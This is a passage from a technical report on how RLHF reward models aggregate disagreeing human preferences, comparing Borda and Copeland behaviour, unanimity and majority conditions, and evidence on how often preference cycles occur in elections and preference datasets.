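*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a general version of the pooling argument. A reward model that computes its score from features of the prompt and response must give the same score to any two responses with the same features, so it can only fit win rates averaged over all the pairs with matching features. Dong and colleagues state this for responses to a single prompt, but the reasoning also applies when responses to different prompts share features.

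Statisticians pool scattered labels to learn about a population. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) develops a method for comparing language models and extends it to designs in which each prompt has at most one labelled pair. The estimator keeps the same form because its target is an average over prompts, and only the model of which pairs get labels has to change. Single labels can thus provide good estimates of population averages. A reward model can therefore also learn the population shares that lead to Borda's ranking, even if no pair is labelled twice.

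Real reward models fall somewhere between complete pooling and memorising each prompt. A large model can usually tell prompts apart, but pooling should be stronger for disagreements that recur across many prompts, such as how blunt an answer should be or when a model should refuse a request, than for a dispute that arises on only one. The single-label theorem therefore offers the least protection for recurring disagreements, where aggregation matters most because they affect far more of a model's behaviour.

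### Taking a majority vote before training

For developers who can afford several raters per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose training on majority verdicts, which they call Copeland RLHF. The loss has one term for each pair:

−(sum over pairs of log σ(r(majority's choice) − r(other response))).

If every rater gives a complete ranking, this method satisfies both majority conditions and Pareto optimality. It also satisfies majority consistency, which means that if more than half the raters rank a response first, it comes first overall. Pareto optimality holds for much the same reason as under Borda's rule. If everyone prefers a response to z, that response beats z and also beats every response that z beats.

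In the five-rater profile, A now comes first, but the vote discards the size of each majority. With λ = 0.1, A leads B by 1.76 and B leads C by the same amount, although only three raters prefer A to B and all five prefer B to C. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's proposal that a model should produce competing responses in proportion to their support.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental" and attribute it to cost. They don't claim that developers chose one label per pair to satisfy the axioms. They say the main limitation of Copeland RLHF is that it needs many more raters and much more data. With only one label per pair, it is identical to ordinary RLHF.

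Small panels don't reliably find the population's majority either. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a random panel of five will favor A 68% of the time. If 60% also prefer A to C and a separate panel judges each pair, A beats both B and C 47% of the time with panels of five and 72% with panels of 25.

Pooling makes small panels more useful. If a new panel votes on each pair in the example of 1,000 similar prompts, B still ranks first with panels of three, because the majority label favours A over each rival on only 65% of the prompts. A overtakes B once that figure exceeds two thirds, which it just does with panels of five. Narrower majorities would require larger panels.

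### Shared parameters and missing pairs

The theorem also assumes that each response can take any score, and the result can fail without this assumption. In Hollender and Kraiczy's one-rater example, each of the three pairs has exactly one label, but the best linear reward ranks one pair against its label. The penalty in the proof above doesn't cause this problem because it acts on each score separately, not on shared weights.

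The assumption that every pair has a label matters too. Suppose people would label A over B, B over C, and C over A. With all three labels, the responses tie. If the dataset leaves out the comparison between C and A, A comes first. Leaving out A and B's comparison puts B first, and leaving out B and C's puts C first. The developer's choice of which pair to leave out therefore decides the winner. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same criticism of RLHF, using a population that has no Condorcet winner. The fitted reward still puts one response first because of which comparisons are in the dataset.

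### How many raters developers use

It is hard to tell whether real training data satisfy the assumption. In the RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes collecting and processing preference data as the most opaque part of modern training after pretraining. Very few open models come with open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are his best examples.

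The common ways of collecting labels have different consequences. The last column of this table assumes free scores and considers one prompt at a time:

| Source of the labels | Exactly one label per pair? | What the scores follow |
|---|---|---|
| One rater ranks all the responses | Yes | That rater's ranking |
| One rater compares the only two responses | Yes | That rater's choice |
| Several raters, with separate votes | No | Borda scores |
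| Several raters, with a majority vote on every pair | Yes, after the vote | The panel's Copeland scores |
| A language model picks a winner in every pair | Yes | The model's Copeland scores |
| A language model gives a probability for every pair | No | Borda scores based on those probabilities |
| Software checks whether each response is correct | No, since two correct responses have no label | Correct responses above incorrect ones |

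InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, is the best-known case of one rater ranking all the responses to a prompt. Its raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Xiao and colleagues cite this procedure to show that real data contain enough comparisons per prompt for cycles to occur. They add that they know of no rule requiring a rater to give a strict ranking. But a ranking can't contain a cycle. If one person ranked all the responses to a prompt, the theorem establishes only that the reward model can reproduce that person's ranking, which is technically majority consistency with a single rater.

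Many public datasets have only two responses per prompt. Product tests often work the same way. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT, which shows a user two responses side by side. The assumption holds trivially in these cases, since each prompt has one pair and one label. Any aggregation of different people's preferences must then happen across prompts, where the theorem doesn't apply.

Accounts differ on how often developers use several raters. Xiao and colleagues say that each comparison usually has at most one. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments take a majority vote, which requires several raters per pair, and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some studies assume developers train on such combined labels, and cite two public datasets, HelpSteer and OpenAssistant Conversations. Either way, the reward model is trained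 on one binary label per pair. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces comparisons to a chosen and a rejected response for training, even if the raters also recorded how strong their preference was. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, for instance, used an eight-point scale.

Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports that the preferences of state-of-the-art judges form cycles in 5–9% of evaluations, and attributes them to random error. If a judge compares every pair once and picks a winner each time, the single-label assumption holds, and a cycle among three responses gives them equal scores. But the theorem's majority is then a majority of one model's choices. Whether those choices match what most people want depends on how the developer trained and instructed the judge.

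A judge's labels can also fall outside the assumption. Averaging several answers from the same judge gives a fraction instead of a clear winner, and Constitutional AI uses the judge's probability directly. In both cases training again follows Borda scores, with the judge's uncertainty replacing disagreement among people. If the judge is 60% confident that A is better than B, 60% confident that A is better than C, and certain that B is better than C, training ranks B first, as it does for the five raters.

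Some preference data involve no rater. Lambert describes pairs in which a correct solution to a mathematics problem beats an incorrect one, or a response written to satisfy a formatting instruction beats one written without it. Such pairs leave hardly any disagreement to aggregate, so the voting-theory objections barely apply to this part of the training data, however many labels each pair has.

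## The reply that responses are not a fixed list of candidates

An election offers voters a short, fixed list of candidates. Every voter can rank the whole list, and the count only has to produce a winner. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe how preference training differs. The possible responses are unlimited, and raters see only samples of them. Each rater compares a few pairs, often on prompts that the developer picked by hand, and nothing guarantees which raters see which pairs. Training must then produce a function that can score any response to any prompt, including responses that no rater saw.

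One could conclude that the voting theorems address a problem developers don't have. The axioms are criteria for how a rule treats the votes cast, but a reward model is useful because it scores responses that nobody has voted on. On this view, only its accuracy on those responses would matter.

Neither Dai and Fleisig nor Halpern and colleagues go that far, although both stress that classical voting theory leaves out generalization. Dai and Fleisig split preference training into two problems: extending preferences to new outputs, and combining the preferences of people who disagree. They say RLHF researchers have worked almost exclusively on the first, which is reasonable only if raters don't disagree in ways that matter.

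### Conditions on pairs and conditions on lists

Axioms about one pair of responses at a time still apply when the set of responses is unlimited. Unanimity is the clearest example, because it requires only two responses and everyone's preference between them.

Axioms about the whole list of candidates are harder to apply to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig find no clear equivalent for resolvability or majority consistency. Resolvability forbids ties, but training doesn't pick a single winner. Majority consistency depends on voters' first choices, and no rater can rank an unlimited set of responses. A Condorcet winner is also hard to identify, because nobody can establish that a majority prefers one response to every other possible response. A response that beats all the others in a sample may lose to the next one the model writes.

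Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity to cover any two responses, seen or unseen, and the whole population of raters. If everyone values the first response more than ε above the second, the reward must also place it more than ε above. With ε = 0, this is ordinary unanimity over every possible pair. A positive ε lets a developer ignore trivial preferences. In the six-response example from the case against RLHF, the majority's weights are (1, 4) and the minority's are (−1, 0), so both blocs value c′ only 0.1 above c. With an ε of 0.2, the reward could rank c above c′ without violating the condition. But comparisons don't show how strongly anyone prefers a response, so nobody could use ordinary preference data to check whether a reward meets the condition for a positive ε.

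Their version of Condorcet consistency changes the condition more. It requires the reward to follow the raters' average valuation, regardless of how many raters prefer each response. It therefore tests average welfare, and a reward model could satisfy it while constantly going against majority preferences.

### How a small reversal spreads

As Halpern and colleagues point out, the shared parameters that let a reward model score unseen responses can also break the guarantees of the underlying voting rule. The unlimited set of responses is therefore a cause of the unanimity failure, so it isn't a reason to dismiss that failure.

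Generalization can also make the failure much larger. In the six-response example, training produces weights of about 0.42 and 0.09, which put c ahead of c′ by only 0.04. Now let the same reward model score two new responses, p with features (0, 1) and q with features (2, 0):

| | Value to the majority bloc | Value to the minority bloc | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 4 | 0 | 0.09 |
| q | 2 | −2 | 0.84 |

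Everyone prefers p to q by two units, yet q scores 0.75 higher. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability and β is 5, the trained policy produces q more than 40 times as often as p. Unlike c and c′, these two responses aren't near-copies.

If the raters also compare p with q, and the developer adds that comparison to the data, the fitted weights change to about −0.12 and 1.02. The reward no longer violates unanimity, since it ranks p above q and c′ above c, as all the raters do. But it now ranks b above a, although two thirds of the raters prefer a.

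### The sample of responses affects the result

Raters usually compare responses that a language model wrote, so the outcome depends partly on which responses the model tends to write. Halpern and colleagues make this explicit by defining a response's Borda score as the chance that a random rater prefers it to another response drawn at random from the sample. The scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss rank responses in the same order as this Borda score.

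In the five-rater profile, B leads A only because of comparisons with C. B wins 100% of its comparisons with C and A wins 60%, so each comparison with C gives B a 0.4 advantage. Each comparison with a response of type A or B gives A a 0.1 advantage. If a share c of the sampled responses are of type C, B comes first when 0.4c > 0.1(1 − c), or c > 20%. If the developer sampled from a better model that rarely writes responses like C, A would come first instead, even though the raters' opinions were the same.

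Near-duplicates change these shares too. Language models often express one answer in many wordings, and Halpern and colleagues note that developers can merge exact copies more easily than paraphrases. With one response of each type, B ranks first. If three paraphrases of A are added and raters split evenly between the paraphrases, C's share falls to one sixth and A overtakes B.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which Halpern and colleagues survey, that standard Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They proposed weighting each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. Paraphrases then split roughly the weight that a single response would have had. The robustness guarantee requires preferences to change gradually as responses change, and depends on how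 the developer measures the distance between responses. Under a measure based on wording, two answers that differ only in the dose of a medicine would be near-duplicates, even though raters would not see them that way.

### Unanimity in every direction

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a suitable choice of comparisons can guarantee unanimity, even for pairs nobody compared. They assume that both the raters and the reward model score responses by weighted sums of fixed features. A rater's preference between two responses then depends only on the direction of the difference between their features, but the training loss also depends on the length of that difference.

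In this setting, unanimity requires the reward to increase along any direction that every rater favours, whether or not the data contain such a comparison. Equivalently, the fitted weights must be a combination of the raters' own weights with no negative coefficients. In the six-response example, the fitted weights equal 0.02 times the majority's weights minus 0.40 times the minority's, which violates unanimity by counting the minority's preferences against them.

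Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training satisfies this condition if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and their lengths follow the same distribution in every direction and for every rater. They also assume that at least two raters have different directions and that the loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss is.

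With evenly spread comparisons, the fitted weights can't give a negative score to a direction x that every rater favours. The loss from one rater depends only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to that rater's weights, and for a given length, a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If the fitted weights gave x a negative score, their mirror image in the plane perpendicular to x would have the same length and a smaller angle to every rater's weights. It would lower the loss for every rater, so the original weights couldn't have been the best fit.

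By symmetry, the weights that best fit the data under the Bradley–Terry loss also point in the same direction as the average of the raters' weights, once each rater's weights are scaled to length 1. This follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. The part of the derivative that depends on the model must point along the fitted weights, because the data are spread evenly in every direction. Each rater's choices add a term that points along that rater's own weights.

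The average for the two blocs in the six-response example is about (−0.17, 0.65). It ranks c′ above c and p above q, as unanimity requires. But it also ranks b above a, although two thirds of the raters prefer a, so pairwise majority consistency still fails.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove this second failure for a wide class of losses. Their proof uses two groups of raters, each of which cares about only one feature, and a different one. If 55% of raters care about the first feature and 45% about the second, the averaging rule weights the features 55 to 45. Changing a response so that it gains 1 on the first feature and loses 1.3 on the second then lowers its score, although 55% of raters prefer the changed version. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. It would require the reward to depend only on the first feature at 55–45 and only on the second at 45–55,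 and many developers would rather have a compromise.

### How uneven real comparisons are

Even if comparisons cover all directions evenly, unanimity can fail when the typical length of a comparison depends on its direction. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen with only two features and two blocs of raters. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Evening out the directions is harder, because it may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

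Real comparisons differ systematically in length, meaning the distance between the two responses' features. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analysed how much each pair of responses changes a reward model during Bradley–Terry training. The size of the update depends on how wrong the model's prediction is, as it should, but also on this distance. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those further apart produced larger updates. On RewardBench, a benchmark that sorts response pairs by task, reasoning pairs were the closest together and produced the weakest updates, while safety and chat pairs were much further apart. If the feature differences also point in different directions for different tasks, as seems likely, the data violate the equal-length condition.

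Reasoning pairs also provide the kind of case that the theoretical examples lacked. A correct program and a copy with one logical error have almost the same features, but the error makes the copy worthless, so anyone who understood the code would prefer the correct program.

Xie and colleagues then changed the loss by dividing each pair's weight by the distance between its responses, relative to a running average. They tested this on two language models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations. In one, it rose from 75.4% to 80.7%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. Average accuracy over all tasks rose by 1 to 2 points, though accuracy fell slightly in some categories. They also used reward models to choose the best of up to 402 responses to a prompt, and a larger reward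 model trained on more data scored the reweighted models' choices higher.

So the loss gives too little weight to close pairs, which lowers accuracy on pairs that matter. But the experiment measures agreement with a benchmark's labels, not how often a reward model reverses a preference that all raters share. Some of the remaining errors must also come from the models' limited ability to recognise bugs.

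The evidence on directions is less direct. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computed the principal components of the feature differences from 550,000 preference pairs. These are the directions along which the differences vary most. If the comparisons covered all directions evenly, no component would stand out. For one model with 2,048-dimensional features, the first component alone achieved 73.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.3% for a final layer trained on the same features. Most of the accurate components among the first 100 came before the fortieth.

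This suggests that real comparisons are concentrated in a few directions. But the features came from a model already trained to predict preferences, which would tend to align them with what raters reward. Luo and colleagues were also looking for components to combine into personalised rewards, and didn't test whether the comparisons covered the directions evenly.

It isn't clear that developers should aim for even coverage anyway. Many directions in a space of 2,048 features may not correspond to any difference between texts that people would write. Rescaling one feature also changes which datasets count as even, and therefore which compromise training reaches. Hollender and Kraiczy themselves ask whether the feature space has a meaningful baseline for rebalancing the data.

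### More expressive reward models expose more disagreement

A larger reward model can tell more responses apart, which should make unanimity failures from shared parameters less common. Dong and colleagues show that it also reveals more of the raters' disagreement. They split a reward model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of perfect predictions, into two parts:

- the embedding loss, which arises because the model gives the same features to responses that raters distinguish;
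- the agreement cost, which arises because no set of scores can reproduce the win rates that remain after merging those responses.

The split between embedding loss and agreement cost is exact. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but tend to raise the agreement cost, because they make more cycles visible.

In their simplest example, three responses form a Condorcet cycle, each beating the next with a two-thirds majority. If the model can't distinguish the first response from the third, the win rates average out to 50% and the cycle disappears. If it can distinguish all three, no scores can reproduce the win rates. Each score difference would have to equal the log-odds of winning, which is log 2. Score differences around a cycle add up to zero, but these log-odds add up to 3 log 2, about 2.1.

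Yet merging the responses doesn't reduce the loss in this example. With either set of features, the best reward gives all three responses the same score, and the excess loss is 0.057 per pair. All of that loss counts as embedding loss with the first set and as agreement cost with the second. People would disagree about the responses whether or not the reward model could detect it.

Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they concluded that the richest representation can be worse than a simpler one.

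That conclusion can't hold for the best possible reward, because they assume that each larger representation keeps every distinction the smaller one makes. Any reward available with the smaller one is then also available with the larger, so the lowest achievable loss can't go up. For the reward models, the rise at high dimensions more likely reflects incomplete fitting. The shift from one part of the loss to the other still matters, because disagreement among raters should make up a growing share of the remaining error as reward models improve. Greater capability therefore won't remove the conflict between Borda scores and majorities.

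When training runs in rounds, the trained policy writes the responses that raters compare next. Dong and colleagues prove that cycles can become more or less common from one round to the next, depending on whether the responses in them have high rewards. In a synthetic test with ten rounds, the total excess loss increased. They also show that the process settles only when every response the policy still produces has the same reward. They call this outcome degenerate, but it includes a policy that always gives the single best response.

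### Contradictions that come from missing context

Some disagreement in preference data isn't disagreement between people. The hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe can be something other than the rater's identity. Suppose one rater judges three answers to the same question three times, with different instructions:

- for accuracy, the ranking is A, B, C;
- for clarity, it is B, C, A;
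- for brevity, it is C, A, B.

If the dataset records the choices but not the instructions, it contains a Condorcet cycle, although the only rater has been perfectly consistent.

Including the instruction in the prompt removes the cycle, because the reward model can then learn three separate rankings. Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt and response together as one candidate, which fits this solution. The reply is most convincing here, because a violation found in data without context may not reflect a real conflict, and better records could fix it without a new voting rule.

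Recording the context of ratings helps only if the model also has that context when someone uses it. A user may not say whether accuracy or brevity matters more, and the model must then balance the two. Similarly, recording raters' identities shows the developer that two groups want different answers, but doesn't determine which answer to give a user whose group the model doesn't know.

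## The reply that the damaging patterns of preference are rare

Someone can accept every theorem about RLHF's voting-theory failures and still doubt that they matter in practice, because each failure requires a particular pattern of preferences that real raters may seldom produce. To judge this reply, we need to know what the patterns are and how often they occur.

### What each failure needs

In a Condorcet cycle, every ranking goes against at least one majority, so every reward model does too. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so an auditor only has to check triples.

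A cycle among three responses A, B and C requires enough disagreement that each is somebody's last choice. If nobody ranks B last, anyone who prefers A to B must rank them A, B, C, so a majority for A over B is also a majority for A over C. The same holds with A and C swapped, so no cycle can form.

Pairwise majority consistency applies only when the majorities form a ranking, so cycles don't violate it. The failure in the five-rater profile was instead a Borda–Condorcet split, this report's term for cases where a Condorcet winner exists but a different response has the top Borda score.

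A split needs a fairly narrow majority. Suppose a share p of raters prefer A to B, and there are n responses. The direct comparison puts A ahead by 2p − 1, measured in shares of raters. B can catch up on another response z only through raters who rank z below B and above A, and all of them belong to the 1 − p who prefer B. B can therefore gain at most (n − 2)(1 − p), and it overtakes A only if

p < (n − 1)/n.

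With three responses, Borda's rule can overrule only majorities smaller than two thirds, and with four responses, only those smaller than three quarters. The limit rises towards unanimity as responses are added. These limits assume complete rankings, unconstrained scores and equal weight for every pair of responses.

Reversing a unanimous preference requires both a constrained reward model and the right preference profile. The agreed pair must have little influence on the fit, and opposed blocs must disagree about other pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy add that disagreement limits the reward's weights in every direction when the disputed pairs span the whole feature space. If a single agreed pair differed in a feature that no disputed pair involved, training could match the unanimous preference by raising that feature's weight, without worsening the fit to the other comparisons.

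### Cycles among random preferences

The main theoretical argument against the reply is a theorem by Liu and colleagues, which later papers describe in conflicting ways. Xiao and colleagues, who are the same five researchers, write that with three raters the chance of a cycle approaches 1 polynomially as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues write that it approaches 1 exponentially as the pool of raters grows. In the theorem itself, the number of responses grows and the approach is exponential. The number of raters stays fixed, at three or more. With n responses,

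P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Liu and colleagues prove this under either of two assumptions about preferences. Under impartial culture, each rater independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Under the Luce model, each response has a weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between fixed bounds however many responses there are, and the constants then depend on those bounds and on the number of raters.

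Under impartial culture, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Three raters can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these form a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). For 99 responses that is 15%, so a cycle exists at least 85% of the time.

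Adding raters has a much smaller effect. For three responses under impartial culture, the chance of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three raters towards 8.8%, a limit that Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated in 1952.

Under the Luce model, adding raters usually removes cycles. The chance that a rater prefers y to z is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. If the weights all differ, most raters in a large enough panel will therefore prefer whichever of two responses has the larger weight, so there will be no cycles. The cycles in this version of the theorem come from asking only a few people, and a reward model could perfectly represent the population they were drawn from. Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively, but their Luce result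 doesn't support that conclusion for the population as a whole.

The theorem's count also includes cycles that do no harm. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and a fourth beats each of them with 51–53% majorities. The fourth has the highest Borda score, so training with free scores ranks it first, and the cycle affects only the order of the other three.

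Liu and colleagues also prove that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, the chance that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, and with large panels the rate approaches 1/n. A split can occur only when there is a Condorcet winner. In this model, pairwise majority consistency therefore rarely fails when there are many responses, because it rarely applies.

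Splits matter more when there are few responses. Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the mixtures were cyclic (the exact probability is 1/16). By a standard calculation in voting theory, Borda's rule misses the Condorcet winner in 4 out of 45 of the mixtures that have one, so about 8.3% of all mixtures contain a split. Counting only cycles would therefore miss more than half of the mixtures that have either problem.

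### Cycles in elections and surveys

Liu and colleagues themselves call impartial culture "often unrealistic". But they also cite a 2001 paper in which Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found a cycle in a poll of Danish voters about who should be prime minister.

Preference cycles seem to be uncommon. In a 2014 review of 37 studies, Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write up an election with a cycle than one without. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests from ranked ballots held by Britain's Electoral Reform Society and found cycles in 0.7% of them. In American election surveys from 1970 to 2004, the figure was 0.4%.

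Models that assume random rankings overstate how often cycles occur in large electorates, because they give both candidates in every pair an equal chance of winning. Even slight agreement among voters can make cycles rare. Suppose nine people in ten rank A, B and C at random and the tenth always ranks them in that order. Then 55% of the population prefer A to B, and 55% prefer A to C. In a panel of 1,001 people drawn from this population, a cycle would require A to lose to B or C, which happens less than 0.2% of the time.

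In a small panel, though, chance alone can produce a cycle. If 55% of the population prefers one response to another, a panel of 17 will still favor the other about a third of the time. Polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website run by the computer scientist Andrew Myers, fit this pattern. Myers found that about 17% of polls with at least ten voters had no Condorcet winner, compared with about 1% of those with at least 300. Datasets of model responses rarely have more than a few dozen raters per prompt, so they resemble the small polls. Some of their cycles would disappear if the developer asked more people.

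Political opinions also have a structure that prevents cycles. Preferences are called single-peaked if the options lie on a line, such as from left to right, and each voter prefers options closer to their own position. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences can't form a cycle in this case. Opinions about responses may often have this structure, for instance when the responses run from cautious to blunt.

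But single-peaked preferences don't rule out splits. The five-rater profile is single-peaked if we place the responses in the order A, B, C. Three raters rank A first, and the other two rank B first and prefer C to A. No cycle is possible, yet Borda's rule puts B above A, the majority's favourite. The rarity of cycles in elections is therefore good evidence about cycles but weak evidence about splits.

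### What data on model responses can reveal

Researchers can detect a cycle or a split only if several people have judged the same three or more responses, and few datasets include such judgments. The main candidates besides CoVal are MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI; Nvidia's HelpSteer2; PRISM, which records conversations between people around the world and various models; Community Alignment, a preference dataset covering five countries; and DICES, a Google dataset about chatbot safety.

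| Dataset | What raters do | Can it show cycles and splits? | Can it show a unanimous pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | About 17 people rank four responses | Yes | Yes |
| MultiPref | Four people compare two responses | No | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | Three or more people score two responses | No | Yes |
| PRISM | One person scores responses in their own conversation | No | No |
| Community Alignment | People pick a favourite from several responses | Not reliably | Only if all pick the same one |
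| DICES | Dozens of people judge the safety of one reply | No | No |

The lack of cycles in most of these datasets is thus a result of their design and no evidence about people's preferences.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of them. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries, each of whom ranked four responses to up to 20 prompts. The prompts are synthetic and concern matters of value, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy and how a manager can legally avoid hiring women for leadership roles. According to OpenAI, three of the four responses to each prompt were meant to cover different realistic opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. The dataset therefore contains more disagreement than ordinary use would produce.

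Counts of cycles and splits in CoVal are hard to find. Holliday and colleagues used its 1,399 profiles to measure violations of other axioms, but those results can't be converted into rates of cycles or splits. In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt by the average position raters gave them. This is Borda's rule, so comparing their rankings with the pairwise majorities would show the splits. The raters' original rankings are also public, so the missing counts would be easy to produce.

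Dong and colleagues come close to measuring cycles in human judgments from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot dialogues, but they measured the minimum loss from using a single reward. That loss can be positive even without a cycle, as in the five-rater profile.

One CoVal prompt shows what a real profile can look like. A user asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A gives a balanced overview, B stresses personal freedom, C defends beef as part of many cultures, and D says that people should definitely stop. Fourteen people ranked the responses by personal preference, with ties allowed:

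| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| A and C | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| A and D | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| B and D | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The majorities rank the responses A, B, C, D. If each tie counts as half a point to both sides, the Borda totals are 32.5, 31.5, 16 and 4, which give the same ranking. The topic is contested and A leads B by a single vote, but there is no cycle or split. The raters mostly prefer the two responses that leave the choice to the reader to the two that take a side. One profile can't establish how often the damaging patterns occur, but it shows that raters can mostly agree about the responses even when the topic is divisive.

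### How often many raters agree

Even if each rater independently prefers the better response with probability 0.95, 17 raters will all prefer it only 42% of the time (0.95¹⁷), and 100 raters only 0.6% of the time. Real agreement is often lower. OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard, about 84% of raters would typically prefer the same response, and 17 raters would be unanimous on only 5% of pairs.

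These figures understate unanimity because some pairs are easier than others. Suppose everyone agrees on half the pairs, and each rater has a 90% chance of preferring the better response on the other half. Average agreement is still 95%, but 17 raters are now unanimous on 58% of pairs and 100 raters on 50%. How often large panels are unanimous depends mostly on how many pairs are obvious, such as a correct answer paired with a nonsensical one.

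In at least 5.6% of CoVal's profiles, there is a pair of responses where no rater prefers the lower-ranked one. At least 2.8% of all pairs in CoVal are of this kind, although some raters may be indifferent. These figures follow from the work of Holliday and colleagues, who counted 79 profiles that fail Ford's condition for the loss to have a minimum. In each of these profiles, the responses divide into an upper and a lower group, and no rater prefers anything in the lower group to anything in the upper. With four responses, at least three of the six pairs then have no dissenter. The true figures must be higher, because the beef profile meets Ford's condition and yet nobody in it prefers D to C.

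So the agreement that Pareto optimality requires occurs even on prompts chosen for being divisive. It is much harder to say how often a reward model reverses that agreement, because the frequency depends on the model's features and all its other training data.

### Whether near-unanimity should count

One careless rater can break unanimity. In the beef profile, only one person preferred D to A. That person marked all four responses as unacceptable, giving the reason "we all deserve good things", and objected to responses that discourage people from eating what they love, a description that fits D far better than A. Without this rater, the preference for A over D would be unanimous. If raters make such slips 1% of the time, a panel of 100 will be unanimous on only 37% of the pairs on which everyone really agrees.

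An auditor could allow for this by testing preferences that nearly all raters share. If each rater has a 95% chance of agreeing, a group of 17 has at most one dissenter 79% of the time, and a group of 100 has at most ten dissenters 99% of the time. The condition would then apply to far more pairs, which weakens the claim that it is rarely relevant.

The constructions against RLHF also hold if a few raters dissent. In the six-response example, the fitted reward places c above c′ by a definite margin. If a very small share of raters switched their preference on that pair, the fitted weights would barely move and c would stay above c′. But with free scores and few responses, a near-unanimous preference is safe. Among four responses, Borda's rule can't overrule a majority of three quarters or more, so only a constrained reward model or unequal weights could.

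When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference, it has made a mistake, because no rater gets what they wanted. Reversing a preference shared by 95% of raters is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a mistake. The other 5% are sometimes right or have more at stake than the majority, so the reversal may protect them from harm.

Small panels can also look unanimous when the population is not. If 5% of people belong to a group that always prefers the response everyone else rejects, a random panel of 17 includes nobody from that group 42% of the time, and its votes all agree.

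### Contested prompts and minorities

A failure can be rare across all prompts but common on some topics. Suppose 2% of prompts are contested, and the trained model goes against the majority preference on a fifth of those and on no others. The overall rate is 0.4%, but someone who mainly asks about religion or politics would encounter the failure far more often. Whether 0.4% is small also depends on the subject, since going against the majority on when a model should discuss suicide matters more than doing so on how to phrase a birthday message.

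Researchers could use CoVal to estimate how often the damaging patterns occur on contested prompts, but not how often they occur overall, because its prompts are not a sample of what people ask. The dataset records how likely each rater is to ask a chatbot a similar question. For the beef prompt, one of the 14 raters said very likely, seven moderately, three slightly and three not at all. An analyst could use these answers to give common questions more weight, although a developer's logs would be a better guide to how common each question is.

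Training can harm a group without breaking any majority condition, as in the Pell Grant example, so a low violation rate doesn't mean that minorities fare well. A violation can even help a minority. In the five-rater profile, putting B first gives the two minority raters their favourite response, while following the majority would give them their last choice.

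## The reply that election axioms are the wrong test for a model

If breaking a majority condition can help a minority, the condition may be a poor test of a language model. Many researchers take the test for granted. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), for instance, treats it as obvious that a ranking learned from human feedback should agree with unanimous and majority preferences. There are three reasons to doubt the test: a model can give different answers on different occasions, raters may disagree because some make mistakes rather than because their preferences conflict, and people's welfare may matter more than how a rule counts their preferences.

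### A model can give more than one answer

An election has to produce a winner, but a policy is a probability distribution over responses. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 40% prefer B. Condorcet consistency would require the model to give A every time. Xiao and colleagues object that this ignores the 40% entirely, and suggest that the model give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. They propose three conditions for such distributions.

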